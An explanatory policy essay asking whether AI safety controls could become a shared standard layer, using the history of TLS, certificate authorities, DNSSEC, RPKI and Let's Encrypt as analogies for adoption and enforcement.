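# Could AI safety become a shared standard layer, as encryption did on the web?

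## How web encryption works and what an AI safety layer would be

Transport Layer Security, or TLS (older versions were called SSL), is a protocol that encrypts a connection between two computers, detects tampering with it and proves which server is at the other end. HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS, and almost all web traffic is now HTTPS. Every browser and web server uses the same protocol, whoever wrote the software, and browser makers have in effect made it compulsory.

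AI safety has no equivalent. A safety control is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter on its answers, a monitor, a test before release or a rule in training. Developers mostly build their own. Could some of these controls become a safety layer, with a common specification that works the same way on any company's model, and could anyone make developers adopt it?

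These questions have become practical in the last few months. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers police themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, makes the comparison with the web explicit in its subtitle, "The HTTPS of AI Governance". However, it argues against copying the web's certificates, because they rely on central authorities, and proposes a blockchain instead.

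### One connection, step by step

Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current specification, sets out three properties a connection should have. Only the two ends can read the data, though an eavesdropper can still see roughly how much there is. Nobody can change the data on the way without the receiving end noticing. The server always has to prove its identity, while the client (usually a browser) has to do so only if the server asks. These properties should hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network between the two ends and can therefore intercept, drop or rewrite any message.

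When someone opens her bank's website, her browser first sends the bank's server a message called the ClientHello. It contains a fresh random number, the TLS versions and encryption methods the browser supports, and a "key share", the browser's half of a calculation that will give both sides the same secret.

The secrecy of the connection depends on that calculation. In its classic form, called Diffie-Hellman, everyone knows a large prime number p and another number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, which is the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends back g^b mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, again mod p. Since (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b, both arrive at the same number. For example, if p = 23 and g = 5, a browser that picks 6 sends 8, a server that picks 15 sends 19, and both end up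 with 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret. With numbers this small, she could find the secrets by trial and error in a minute. With a prime hundreds of digits long, the scheme depends on nobody having a fast enough method to find them.

The server picks from the browser's lists and replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choices and its own key share. If the browser and server have no method in common, the server has to end the connection. Otherwise, both sides now have the same secret and encrypt everything they send from here on.

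But the browser has only agreed on a secret with whoever answered, and that could be an attacker on the café's wifi pretending to be the bank. To rule this out, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs it after checking that whoever requested it controls the website's name. The server sends its certificate to the browser, but anyone who has visited the bank's site can have a copy. So the server also signs the whole handshake up to that point with the private key that matches the certificate, which only the bank should have. The signature covers the browser's fresh random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature. Finally, a keyed checksum over all the messages reveals tampering, such as an attacker editing the browser's opening list so that only weak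 encryption methods remain.

The browser must still check whether to trust the CA. It uses a root store, the list of certificate authorities that a browser or operating system trusts. A CA on the list usually signs a certificate for a subordinate CA, which in turn signs the website's, and the browser follows the signatures upward to see whether they lead to a CA on the list. Google keeps the list for Chrome. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a CA applies, meets published minimum requirements and stays under review, and Google can remove it at its own discretion. If a website's certificate comes from an unrecognised CA, visitors can see a warning or an error page. A computer's owner can override Google's list to some extent. On a Mac, Chrome also accepts certificates that the machine's settings mark as "Always Trust", according to Chromium's *Frequently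 Asked Questions*. Companies use this kind of local trust for their internal sites.

If every check passes, the browser sends its own closing checksum and begins exchanging data with the server. TLS splits that data, including the login page the customer sees, into records and protects each one separately.

No government runs this system. Grindal et al. (2024) describe it as a public good that private actors produce through collective action, because certificate authorities and browser makers depend on each other. A certificate is useless if browsers ignore it, and a browser maker would struggle to check every website's identity itself. The two groups agree on common rules through an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum.

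### What makes the arrangement enforceable

Four properties of TLS matter for the comparison with AI. One is that its goal is exact, which is probably the property people most take for granted. A cryptographer can formally state that "only the two endpoints can read this" and then try to prove or break that claim. But an exact goal doesn't guarantee success. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the flaws.

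The exact goal makes it clear what a repair would be. Three days before that statement, the US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to new encryption and for "cryptographic agility". Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, explains this as the ability to swap algorithms quickly when someone finds a mathematical shortcut. TLS already has much of this ability, because browser and server negotiate their methods in each handshake. The swap can still be slow and expensive, especially for equipment whose encryption is built in for its whole working life, but it doesn't require a new debate about what secrecy means. A goal such as "the model does not help anyone build a weapon" is less exact, because two careful people can read the same answer about chemistry and disagree on whether it meets that goal.

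A browser can also check compliance itself while setting up the connection, before any private data moves, so it doesn't have to rely on a past inspection of the server. But although the browser can verify that a CA signed the certificate, it can't check whether the CA properly vetted the applicant first. Attackers who obtained forged certificates exploited this gap. The live check therefore covers only the final step, and the earlier steps depend on institutions.

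When a TLS handshake fails, the browser refuses the connection. This does the browser maker little harm, since users mostly blame the site, but a shop whose customers see an error page loses money within the hour. The browser is therefore an enforcement point, meaning a party that many others must pass through and that can refuse those who do not comply. This lets a handful of browser makers change what millions of website owners do. Whether AI safety could become a similar shared layer depends largely on whether AI has any such party, and on whether that party would be willing to refuse anyone important.

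Finally, TLS gives everything it carries the same protection, whether that is a bank statement, a love letter or a racist pamphlet. Rescorla describes it as independent of the application protocol, so other protocols can run on top of it. I suspect this helped adoption a lot, as it would for any similar standard, because engineers in rival companies and hostile countries could agree on the protocol without agreeing on what people ought to publish.

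The same indifference limits what TLS can do. It proves who is at the other end, but not whether they are honest. A fraudster who registers a domain name one letter away from a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and the browser will encrypt the victim's password on its way to him. NAVER Cloud Trust Services, a certificate authority, warns in its policy that certificates "do not guarantee that the Subject is trustworthy, honest" or safe to do business with. Even the CA/Browser Forum's guidelines for the more demanding "extended validation" certificates aim only to confirm who controls a website. This is tolerable for web encryption, which was only meant to provide secrecy and confirm identity, but a good part of what people want from AI safety lies in what certificates leave unverified.

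### Four things an AI safety layer could mean

People who call for shared AI safety standards can have quite different things in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart.

| Meaning | What the standard would fix | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Signals passed between systems | The format of labels and identities, e.g. a mark that AI made an image, or a signed identity for an AI agent | The software that receives the signal, on arrival |
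| (b) A control placed around any model | How a filter or monitor plugs in, what it has to catch and how often | The company that deploys it, or a tester who runs the same attacks on every product |
| (c) Evidence of tests and audits | Which tests count, the form of the report, and the link between a report and one particular model | An auditor first, then customers or regulators who verify the signed result |
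| (d) A common rule for how models behave | The rule, plus a way to measure whether a model follows it | Evaluators before release, investigators after an incident |

Shared signals come closest to TLS. "This company's system produced this file" is an exact claim, and the receiving software can immediately verify a signature on it, whatever the file contains. Shared signals also have the same limit as TLS. A website can use a signed identity to verify whose agent is visiting, but not to determine what the agent will do. Labels have a further weakness that certificates lack. A browser expects a certificate from every HTTPS site, so a missing one stands out, but a missing label on a picture isn't suspicious because nearly all pictures ever taken lack one.

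A control placed around the model depends less on how the developer trained it, so the same filter could in principle screen the inputs and outputs of any company's system. Industry groups have begun to publish shared material of this sort. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes one alliance that presented guidelines and open tools for securing AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code) at a security conference in August 2026. A filter is harder to standardize than a digital signature, which is either valid or not, because it misses some bad requests and blocks some good ones. A standard would have to set how much of each error is acceptable. Users also can't normally tell whether the filter is running.

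Evidence of testing has a similar problem, which Tang (2026) describes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. Before a release, a developer may publish a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, and invite outside auditors to test its claims. But no outsider can then confirm that the audited system is the one the public is now using, or that the record of the tests is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where the norm is to publish builds that others can reproduce, with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for each component. Attestation, meaning signed and machine-checkable evidence of what software ran on what hardware, might solve part of this problem for AI.

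If AI safety became a shared layer, it would work much like a web certificate. A third party would do the slow work of examining a system in advance and sign a statement that everyone else could verify almost instantly. As with a certificate, the signature would be only as reliable as the examiner. But an AI auditor may have a harder job than a certificate authority, which only has to check whether an applicant controls a domain name. The auditor would have to judge whether a system is safe enough, using tests that may miss the case that matters.

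A common rule for behaviour would be the most ambitious of the four, and existing efforts are still some distance from it. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles call for "a human-centred approach" to developing and applying AI, which is too general a phrase for anyone to tell from a transcript whether a model has complied. Other efforts start with measurement. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to help developers establish good practice that could later feed into formal standards, though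 the institute, a British government body, says it does not seek to mandate anything.

These four commitments are separate. A company can agree to common incident reports without accepting a shared rule about what its model may say, and a government can require audits without choosing a filter. The web's record is more relevant to some of the four than to others, so a success for labels would be weak evidence about shared rules for behaviour.

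### How far an analogy can carry

People in AI policy often argue from older technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines this habit. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these mainly because influential people already propose to borrow from them, so they are a sample of popular analogies and can't show how technologies in general turn out.

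Vermeer concludes that none of the four precedents is a perfect match, and that the right one depends on what AI turns out to be like. If dangerous AI needs huge resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may fit. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI poses serious risks and is also cheap to build, he leans towards the genetic engineering model, in which researchers agreed among themselves on norms and limits, and he warns against the way the US government handled encryption.

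Vermeer's "cautionary tale" is about attempts to stop encryption from spreading, and is not a case against copying TLS. For about two decades, American rules treated encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, American software firms lost sales, and weak "export-grade" options stayed in technical standards, where they caused security holes long after the rules had gone. The making of TLS belongs at least as much to his internet case, which he regards as close to the best that a partnership led by the private sector can achieve. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open standards body that publishes the TLS specification, turned down a US government request to change its protocols to give authorities lawful access to communications.

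Web encryption offers both a success story and a failure story, and the lesson a writer draws will tend to depend on which one they choose. Examples of early standardisation also support different lessons. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, praise the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, at which delegates from twenty nations agreed on standards before incompatible systems took root. They also criticise a 2007 European directive on environmental data, whose detailed specifications suited static datasets but later clashed with real-time sensors. Both standards came early, but only the first fixed the right things, whether through luck or wisdom, and it is hard to see how anyone could have confidently told them apart at the time. The paper's advice to standardise definitions early and keep the framework adaptable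 is sensible, but it leaves open what exactly to standardise now.

Analogies are more useful for identifying conditions to look for. Faveri and colleagues find one in the later history of the telegraph, which relied on mutual trust until Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War. They conclude that AI standards should rest on verification and assume that trust will break down. Unlike a pledge between AI companies, TLS meets this condition, because it is designed to treat the network as hostile from the first message.

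Vermeer's encryption history points to another condition, namely whose interests the technology serves. The bank and its customer both want TLS to work, and it blocks only the intruder between them. Some AI safety controls are similar, such as a defence that stops a malicious web page from hijacking a user's agent. But a filter against weapons advice has to work against the user, who may be the paying customer, so it is closer to the export controls than to TLS. Vermeer is sceptical of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and recalls that the US government tried and failed to restrict open-source cryptography. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, raise the same difficulty because a user who runs one on his own machine can leave the filter out.

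## 1994 to 2009: Encryption stays optional

Web encryption began as a way to sell server software. According to *TLS*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, Netscape was giving away the first commercial web browser in 1994 and hoping to make money from the first commercial web server. Shops had little reason to buy a server unless customers felt safe entering card numbers, and web traffic was then unencrypted. Netscape gave the problem to an engineer, Kipp Hickman, who designed and built the SSL encryption protocol in three months, according to Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*.

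SSL needed changes only in the browser and the server, both of which Netscape made. Encrypting every network packet would have meant changing operating systems that Netscape didn't control. The Columbia slides list that approach among the "obvious—but impossible" ones.

SSL was already Netscape's own product when Hickman (1995), in *The SSL Protocol*, set out its design as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An IETF working group later developed version 3.0 into TLS 1.0, published in 1999, as O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol* records. Some of the protocols AI companies now share also spread because they were useful.

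### Why most sites did without it

Seven years after TLS became a standard, few websites used it. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) put the number of server certificates at under 300,000, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. Even if every certificate had belonged to a .com site, less than 1% of those names would have had one.

Encrypting a site was a modest burden for a bank and an annoyance for everyone else. A certificate cost from $20 to almost $1,000. The site's administrator had to generate a key, buy the certificate and install both by hand, and the cryptography then used a significant part of the server's computing power.

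Small sites had a further problem, because hosting companies put many of them on one machine with one network address. In early versions of the protocol, the server had to present its certificate before the browser sent the name of the site the visitor wanted. The server therefore couldn't select the right certificate for a shared address, so each secure site needed its own. A later extension to TLS let the browser include the site's name in its opening message, but hosts couldn't rely on it while many visitors used browsers that didn't support it.

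Sites that did pay for encryption got less protection than they might have expected. Browsers tried unencrypted HTTP first unless the address began with "https", and most secure sites used an unencrypted page to redirect visitors to the encrypted one. An attacker could tamper with that first page. Visitors were supposed to notice whether encryption was on, a task that Ozment and Schechter say "has proven intractable for most". Financial Cryptography's *H3* (2007), a blog post about email encryption, concluded from this sort of experience that a protocol should have only one mode, which should be secure.

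Online shops were the main exception, because they had card numbers to protect and Visa and Mastercard required them to use HTTPS. The rule got merchants to adopt HTTPS but had little effect on the rest of the web.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Ozment and Schechter explain this with a simple model. Each user has a fixed cost of adopting a security technology and a benefit that depends on who else has adopted it and never shrinks as more people join. Users can watch what others do, so each one waits until the benefit exceeds the cost. The technology then spreads by itself only if users can join in some order where each one gains at the moment of joining. Often no such order exists, even though everyone would gain if they all joined together. They call this the bootstrapping problem.

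Suppose adopting encryption costs each site $100 and brings it a benefit worth $200 times the share of sites that have adopted. If every site adopts, each comes out $100 ahead. But the first site to adopt gains almost nothing, and a site that adopts when 30% have done so gains $60, for a net loss of $40. A site breaks even only when half of all sites have adopted, so no site has a reason to adopt before then.

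Now suppose that shops gain an extra 150 from encryption whatever anyone else does, so they adopt it immediately. If shops are 60% of all sites, the others would then gain 120 from adopting, so they follow. If shops are only 10%, the others would gain only 20, so adoption stops at 10%. HTTPS adoption stalled in roughly this way. For simplicity, this example assumes that each adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add more than later ones, which moves the tipping point below half but doesn't remove it.

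They list several ways past the tipping point, which the same numbers can illustrate.

| Remedy | Effect if shops are 10% of sites | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for everyone | A fine of 90 for staying out, added to the gain of 20, exceeds the cost of 100 | None on the internet, where no government has worldwide reach |
| Mandate for some | It must bring in more than another 40% of sites, after which the rest follow | Visa's and Mastercard's rule for merchants |
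| Bundling with something useful | An extra worth 90 to every site works as well as the fine | IPsec, a packet-encryption standard, bundled into the newer Internet Protocol, IPv6 |
| A large group moving together | If 45% of sites switch at once, the share is 55% and the rest stand to gain 110 | Companies that bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Subsidy | If the cost falls to 15, the gain of 20 is enough | US funding for free software that signs domain names |

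The card companies' rule covered too few sites to make encryption standard across the web. A subsidy can work from a much smaller base, which helps explain why free certificates, along with pressure from browser makers, mattered so much after 2010.

Most of these remedies assume that adopters would be better off once everyone had joined. That assumption is weaker for AI safety. If three quarters of the network benefit in the example went to people who adopt nothing, an adopter would gain at most 50, even with everyone on board, for a cost of 100. Society would still benefit overall, but there would be no tipping point, and a coalition that got everyone to adopt would collapse as soon as members were free to leave. Sustaining adoption would take a lasting mandate, a lasting payment or a much cheaper control. A filter against weapons advice is close to this case, since the people it protects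 are mostly strangers to the developer, while a defence against hijacked agents is closer to the case of the shops.

The paper describes a second obstacle, which applies to any technology that proves where a message came from. Bob receives an unsigned email that claims to be from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, he should throw it away. If she has never signed anything, it may well be genuine, and Bob usually has no secure way to find out whether she signs her mail. If he accepts unsigned mail, he loses the main benefit of signatures, but if he rejects it, he won't hear from most of the honest people he knows. Browser makers had the same problem in 2006, because if they had refused every site without a certificate, they would have shut their users out of nearly the whole web. Software that checks for labels on AI-made images has this problem today.

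### What successful protocols had in common

Two years later, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared protocols that had spread with ones that hadn't. Their report, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), came from the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF. The factors that stood out were meeting a real need, with benefits that outweighed the drawbacks, and giving early adopters some gain even while the rest of the internet ignored the protocol. Protocols succeeded most easily when the organisations that had to do the work also benefited.

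Technical quality had little effect on a protocol's early adoption. Thaler and Aboba admit that many successful protocols would fail the IETF's own review today. WEP, the first encryption scheme for wifi, spread despite serious flaws because it was the only option and the owner of a network could switch it on without asking anyone. Multicast, a method of sending one video stream to many receivers across the internet, failed after years of work. Every router between sender and receiver had to support it, and the companies that ran the routers got little of the benefit.

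HTTPS falls between these two. Browsers already supported it, so a shop could protect its customers without waiting for other shops, but for a site with nothing obvious to protect, it brought costs and little benefit. By this account, security tends to be added late because attackers take little interest in a protocol until many people use it. The web, for example, became popular with no protection for card numbers.

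This is discouraging for a standard that mainly protects outsiders. A developer that adds a safety control pays for it, much as the router companies would have paid for multicast. The report mentions that a government or other body could get around this problem by adding incentives. It gives no rule for how large they should be, and none of its main case studies tests whether such incentives can get a security standard adopted when users don't otherwise want it.

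### Signed domain names

TLS could easily have ended up like DNSSEC, a security standard from the same community that most of its potential users still haven't adopted. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a server. In its original form, DNS answers are unsigned, so an attacker on the network path can forge an answer and send the visitor to a different server. DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures, in which a key for the top of the directory signs the key for .com, which signs the key for example.com, which signs the address.

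Ozment and Schechter were optimistic about DNSSEC in 2006. They expected a mandate for US government agencies, subsidised software and useful add-ons to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they wouldn't say how soon. They knew of at least one domain seller that supported DNSSEC. The security committee of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, hadn't yet made a recommendation.

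Twenty years later, the forecast looks inaccurate. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, puts the 2025 rate of signature checking at 36% and the share of domains with a complete signed link to the directory above them at 7%. CircleID, an internet industry site, argues that the 7% is the better measure of adoption because it reflects what domain owners chose, while internet providers largely decide whether anyone checks. In September 2026, about 10% of queries to the public directory service of Cloudflare, a large network company, were for signed domains, and only 0.54% ended in an end-to-end check, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

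Domain owners have good reasons to hesitate before adding signatures. Setup takes several manual steps, often with more than one company, and a mistake with the keys can make the site unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures. HTTPS has probably also reduced the benefit of signatures, because a server reached through a forged address can't prove it is the real site.

Automation would remove much of the work, and the registries for Swiss, Czech and Swedish domains already use it successfully. But .com, with 159.4 million names, can't adopt it without ICANN's approval. So on this point ICANN has slowed DNSSEC, though it is the central body that might have promoted it. APNIC's post compares the manual procedures with those for web certificates before automation. That comparison is encouraging if the work involved was the main problem, but less so if domain owners don't see the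 point of DNSSEC.

With DNSSEC, as with many AI safety controls, the adopter notices every failure but hardly any of the successes. A domain owner finds out at once when a bad key takes the site down, but never learns that a visitor's provider discarded a forged DNS answer. Similarly, an AI company hears from the customer whose harmless request a filter blocked. Making a control easy to install encourages adoption only up to a point, because the adopter must also trust that the control will rarely go wrong.

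### Signed routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the addresses they can reach. Other networks accept these announcements by default, so a network can attract traffic meant for another, by accident or on purpose. Researchers had proposed several secure versions of BGP by 2006, but *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) found little progress in getting networks to use any of them.

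Two later designs were adopted to very different degrees. BGPsec (2017) has each network sign a route before passing it on, so that a receiver can verify the whole path. It is "essentially undeployed", according to *Beyond Origin Validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026), because a single non-participating network on the path strips out the security information. The other design, RPKI, checks much less. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can drop conflicting announcements. This gives some protection even when most networks ignore it.

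RPKI grew slowly and then quite fast. On 1 May 2024, signed statements for the first time covered a majority of routes for IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address (Madory and Snijders, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). By 29 June 2026 they covered a record 67.43% of all routes (Ipregistry, *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, 2026). But signing does nothing unless other networks check the statements. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) found a similar level, with 2,942 of 21,827 networks protected.

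These low figures understate the effect because the large carriers do much of the filtering, which also protects the smaller networks that buy service from them. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, an analysis by the network monitoring company Kentik, finds that announcements that fail the check rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Signing can also depend on a few parties. China's national registry raised the country's coverage from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, mostly through a handful of very large signed statements.

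A standard can protect outsiders even if some participants don't adopt it, provided that it works when only some do and that the adopters include the parties that carry most of the traffic. For AI, a small group of developers and cloud companies might have the role that carriers have in internet routing. A design like BGPsec would be a bad model, because a single participant that doesn't adopt it defeats the protection the others have put in place.

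RPKI's success is also limited, because it verifies which network may announce an address but not the route the announcement took. In August 2022 an attacker falsely announced some of Amazon's addresses using a network number that belonged to Amazon. The announcement passed the check, and the attacker used it to show a fake page to users of a cryptocurrency service and steal about $235,000. Servillo and colleagues expect more such attacks as checking spreads, since attackers will turn to whatever the standard leaves out. An AI safety standard that tested for only one kind of misuse could likewise shift attackers to other kinds, while its certificate made buyers feel safer than they were.

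### The first mandate made encryption weaker

Governments did intervene in web encryption during these years, but the first American mandate required weaker encryption. US export rules treated strong cryptography as a weapon, and they applied to SSL. *FREAK Attack* (Woodfield, 2015) explains that the rules limited keys for RSA, a common encryption method, to 512 bits in any version meant for export. The aim was encryption strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. Because an American server might have to talk to an exported browser, the protocol included the weak "export" methods alongside the strong ones.

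The US government later relaxed the rules, but many servers still supported the weak methods. In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA and Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could change the browser's opening message to request export encryption. A server that still supported it would send back a temporary 512-bit key. A correctly written browser would reject a key it had not requested, but some widely used software accepted it, according to CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). The attacker could then break the key and read everything sent over the connection.

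By then, breaking one of these keys took a few hours and as little as $100, Feisty Duck estimated. Some servers reused a "temporary" key for a long time, so breaking it once could compromise many connections. More than a third of the sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The researchers' notice, which Vulners reproduces, lists the National Security Agency's website among those that still supported the weak methods.

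FREAK relied on a bug in the browser's software. Logjam, an attack that Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues disclosed the same year in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It also downgraded connections to export-grade encryption, this time by weakening Diffie-Hellman, the calculation that produces the shared secret. In the versions of TLS then in use, the server signed its half of the calculation but not the choice of method, so the browser couldn't tell that an attacker had swapped a strong method for an export one. The closing checksum should have exposed the change, but its key came from the shared secret, which the attacker had by then worked out.

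Most of the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same few primes. The team did that computation once for the most common 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections almost immediately, which exposed 80% of the servers that still offered this export method. They estimated that a government could do the same for a 1,024-bit prime, and that breaking the most common one would allow silent eavesdropping on 18% of the million most popular HTTPS sites.

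For AI, the export rules show that a mandate can reach a whole layer of technology and still harm the people who depend on it. A rule on AI safety would have a better purpose, but it would also be built into products that outlast it. A required filter or test that attackers have learned to beat could stay in use for years because companies still need it for compliance. Logjam shows another risk, particular to shared standards. Sharing a prime was convenient and looked harmless, but it let an attacker reuse the results of one hard calculation against a large part of the web. If every AI company used the same filter, an attacker could reuse the work of defeating it in the same way.

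## 2010 to 2026: Browsers make encryption the default

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Anyone who ran it on an open wifi network could see which people nearby were logged in to sites such as Facebook and Twitter, and take over an account by clicking on a name. Most of these sites encrypted the login page, which protected the password. But they then recognised the user by a cookie, a short string that the browser attaches to every request, and they left those requests unencrypted. Engineers had known about this weakness for years, but Firesheep let people without technical skill exploit it. Gmail had made HTTPS its default in January 2010, and Twitter did the same in February 2012.

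In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that described how the agency and its British partner collected internet traffic in bulk. The IETF responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which asks protocol designers to make mass surveillance harder where they can, whatever the motives of the people doing it. Websites didn't have to follow it, but the IETF's engineers were now expected to treat mass surveillance as a technical problem to fix.

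Website owners also had a more selfish reason to encrypt. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) lists threats that had little to do with card numbers, such as internet providers that profiled their customers and inserted adverts into other companies' pages. A newspaper that encrypted its site stopped this immediately, even if no other newspaper did. In the model from the 2000s, where each site waits for the others, these threats gave many more sites a reason to go first.

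### Rewards for switching

Browser makers and Google's search team then added rewards for sites that used HTTPS. In August 2014 Google began to rank these sites slightly higher in search results. Google called this "a very lightweight signal", but people whose income depends on search rankings tend to respond even to small ranking changes.

Another reward for encrypting was speed. HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, came out in 2015. The standard allowed unencrypted use, but the major browsers supported it only over TLS, so site owners who wanted the extra speed had to encrypt. Ozment and Schechter had listed this kind of bundling among their remedies in 2006.

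Browsers also restricted some new features to encrypted pages. One was service workers, scripts that keep running after the user leaves a page and let a site work offline. In April 2016 Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages the user's location. Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017) that browser makers wanted to keep network attackers from abusing such powerful features. For instance, an attacker who could insert a service worker into an unencrypted page might keep control long after the victim had left the network.

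The White House ordered US federal agencies to move their websites to HTTPS. 18F (2017), a government technology office, found that the share of executive-branch domains supporting HTTPS had since risen from a clear minority to a clear majority. The government was by then ahead of the private sector. The order worked on sites the government ran, so it is weak evidence about what a government could do about sites run by others.

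### Let's Encrypt makes it free and automatic

None of this made certificates easier to get. In 2015 the five largest CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, according to Aas and colleagues. The extra computing that had put sites off in 2006 had become negligible, but administrators still often needed over an hour to install a certificate they already had, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. About 20% of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

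Two groups were trying to fix this in 2012. One was at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the other was at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They joined forces in May 2013 and set up a nonprofit to run a new certificate authority, Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

Browsers don't trust a new CA at first, and getting onto the root stores can take years to have any effect because old phones and computers keep old lists. Let's Encrypt's founders considered buying a trusted root from another CA for $1 million to $8 million. Instead, they made a deal with an existing CA, IdenTrust, to vouch for their certificates, so browsers accepted them from the first day. Aas and colleagues think this was essential. They contrast it with DANE, a scheme for publishing server keys through DNSSEC's signed domain names, which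 needed browsers to change first. No major browser supported DANE, so hardly any server used it, and browser makers had no reason to add support.

Let's Encrypt issues certificates through a protocol called ACME, which lets a program on the web server deal with the CA without any human involvement. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the CA. This is its account, and it signs its later requests with the private key.
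2. It sends an order that lists the domain names it wants on the certificate.
3. For each name, the CA makes up a random token and sends it back with a choice of challenges.
4. The program picks a challenge. In the most common one, it puts a file containing the token at a fixed address on the website.
5. It tells the CA that the file is ready, and the CA tries to fetch it from that address. If the right file is there, the applicant evidently controls the site.
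6. The program sends a formal signing request with the public key that the website will use. The CA signs the certificate and returns it.

The certificate lasts 90 days, after which the program must repeat the process to get a new one. The founders chose this short lifetime to push people to automate renewal, since few want to do it by hand every quarter.

In a second type of challenge, the applicant puts the token in the domain's DNS records instead of on the site. Let's Encrypt requires this type for "wildcard" certificates, which cover every subdomain, because someone who controls a single web page may not control the whole domain.

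The check is unreliable if its assumptions about who can do what on a server are wrong. An earlier type of challenge asked the applicant to install a special certificate on the server. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that at many hosting companies, where customers share machines, one customer could pass this test for another's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately and later replaced it. The check still has a deeper weakness, because the CA fetches the token over a connection that can't yet be secure, since the site may not have a certificate. An attacker who can reroute the CA's traffic can therefore pass the test.

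### Why free wasn't enough

StartCom, another CA, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. That fee became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their certificates. Other CAs had automated parts of the process, but for a fee. Let's Encrypt was the first to combine free certificates with automation, and Aas and colleagues argue that each depended on the other.

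Certificates could be free only because no person handled them. The nonprofit spent about $3.0 million in 2018, not counting donated services, and had 91 million certificates in force in January 2019, so each cost it roughly three cents. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding. In the earlier model's terms, this was a subsidy, but a very small one for the number of certificates it paid for.

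Automation also depended on certificates being free, since it is worth much less if every certificate needs a payment. A small site's renewal would fail when its credit card expired, and a hosting company would have to bill its customers or absorb the cost. The hosting company Unified Layer, the largest user of Let's Encrypt, had nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates. At the average 2015 list price, those certificates would have cost about $6 billion a year. A customer of that size would no doubt have got a discount, but it is hard to imagine one big enough to make them affordable.

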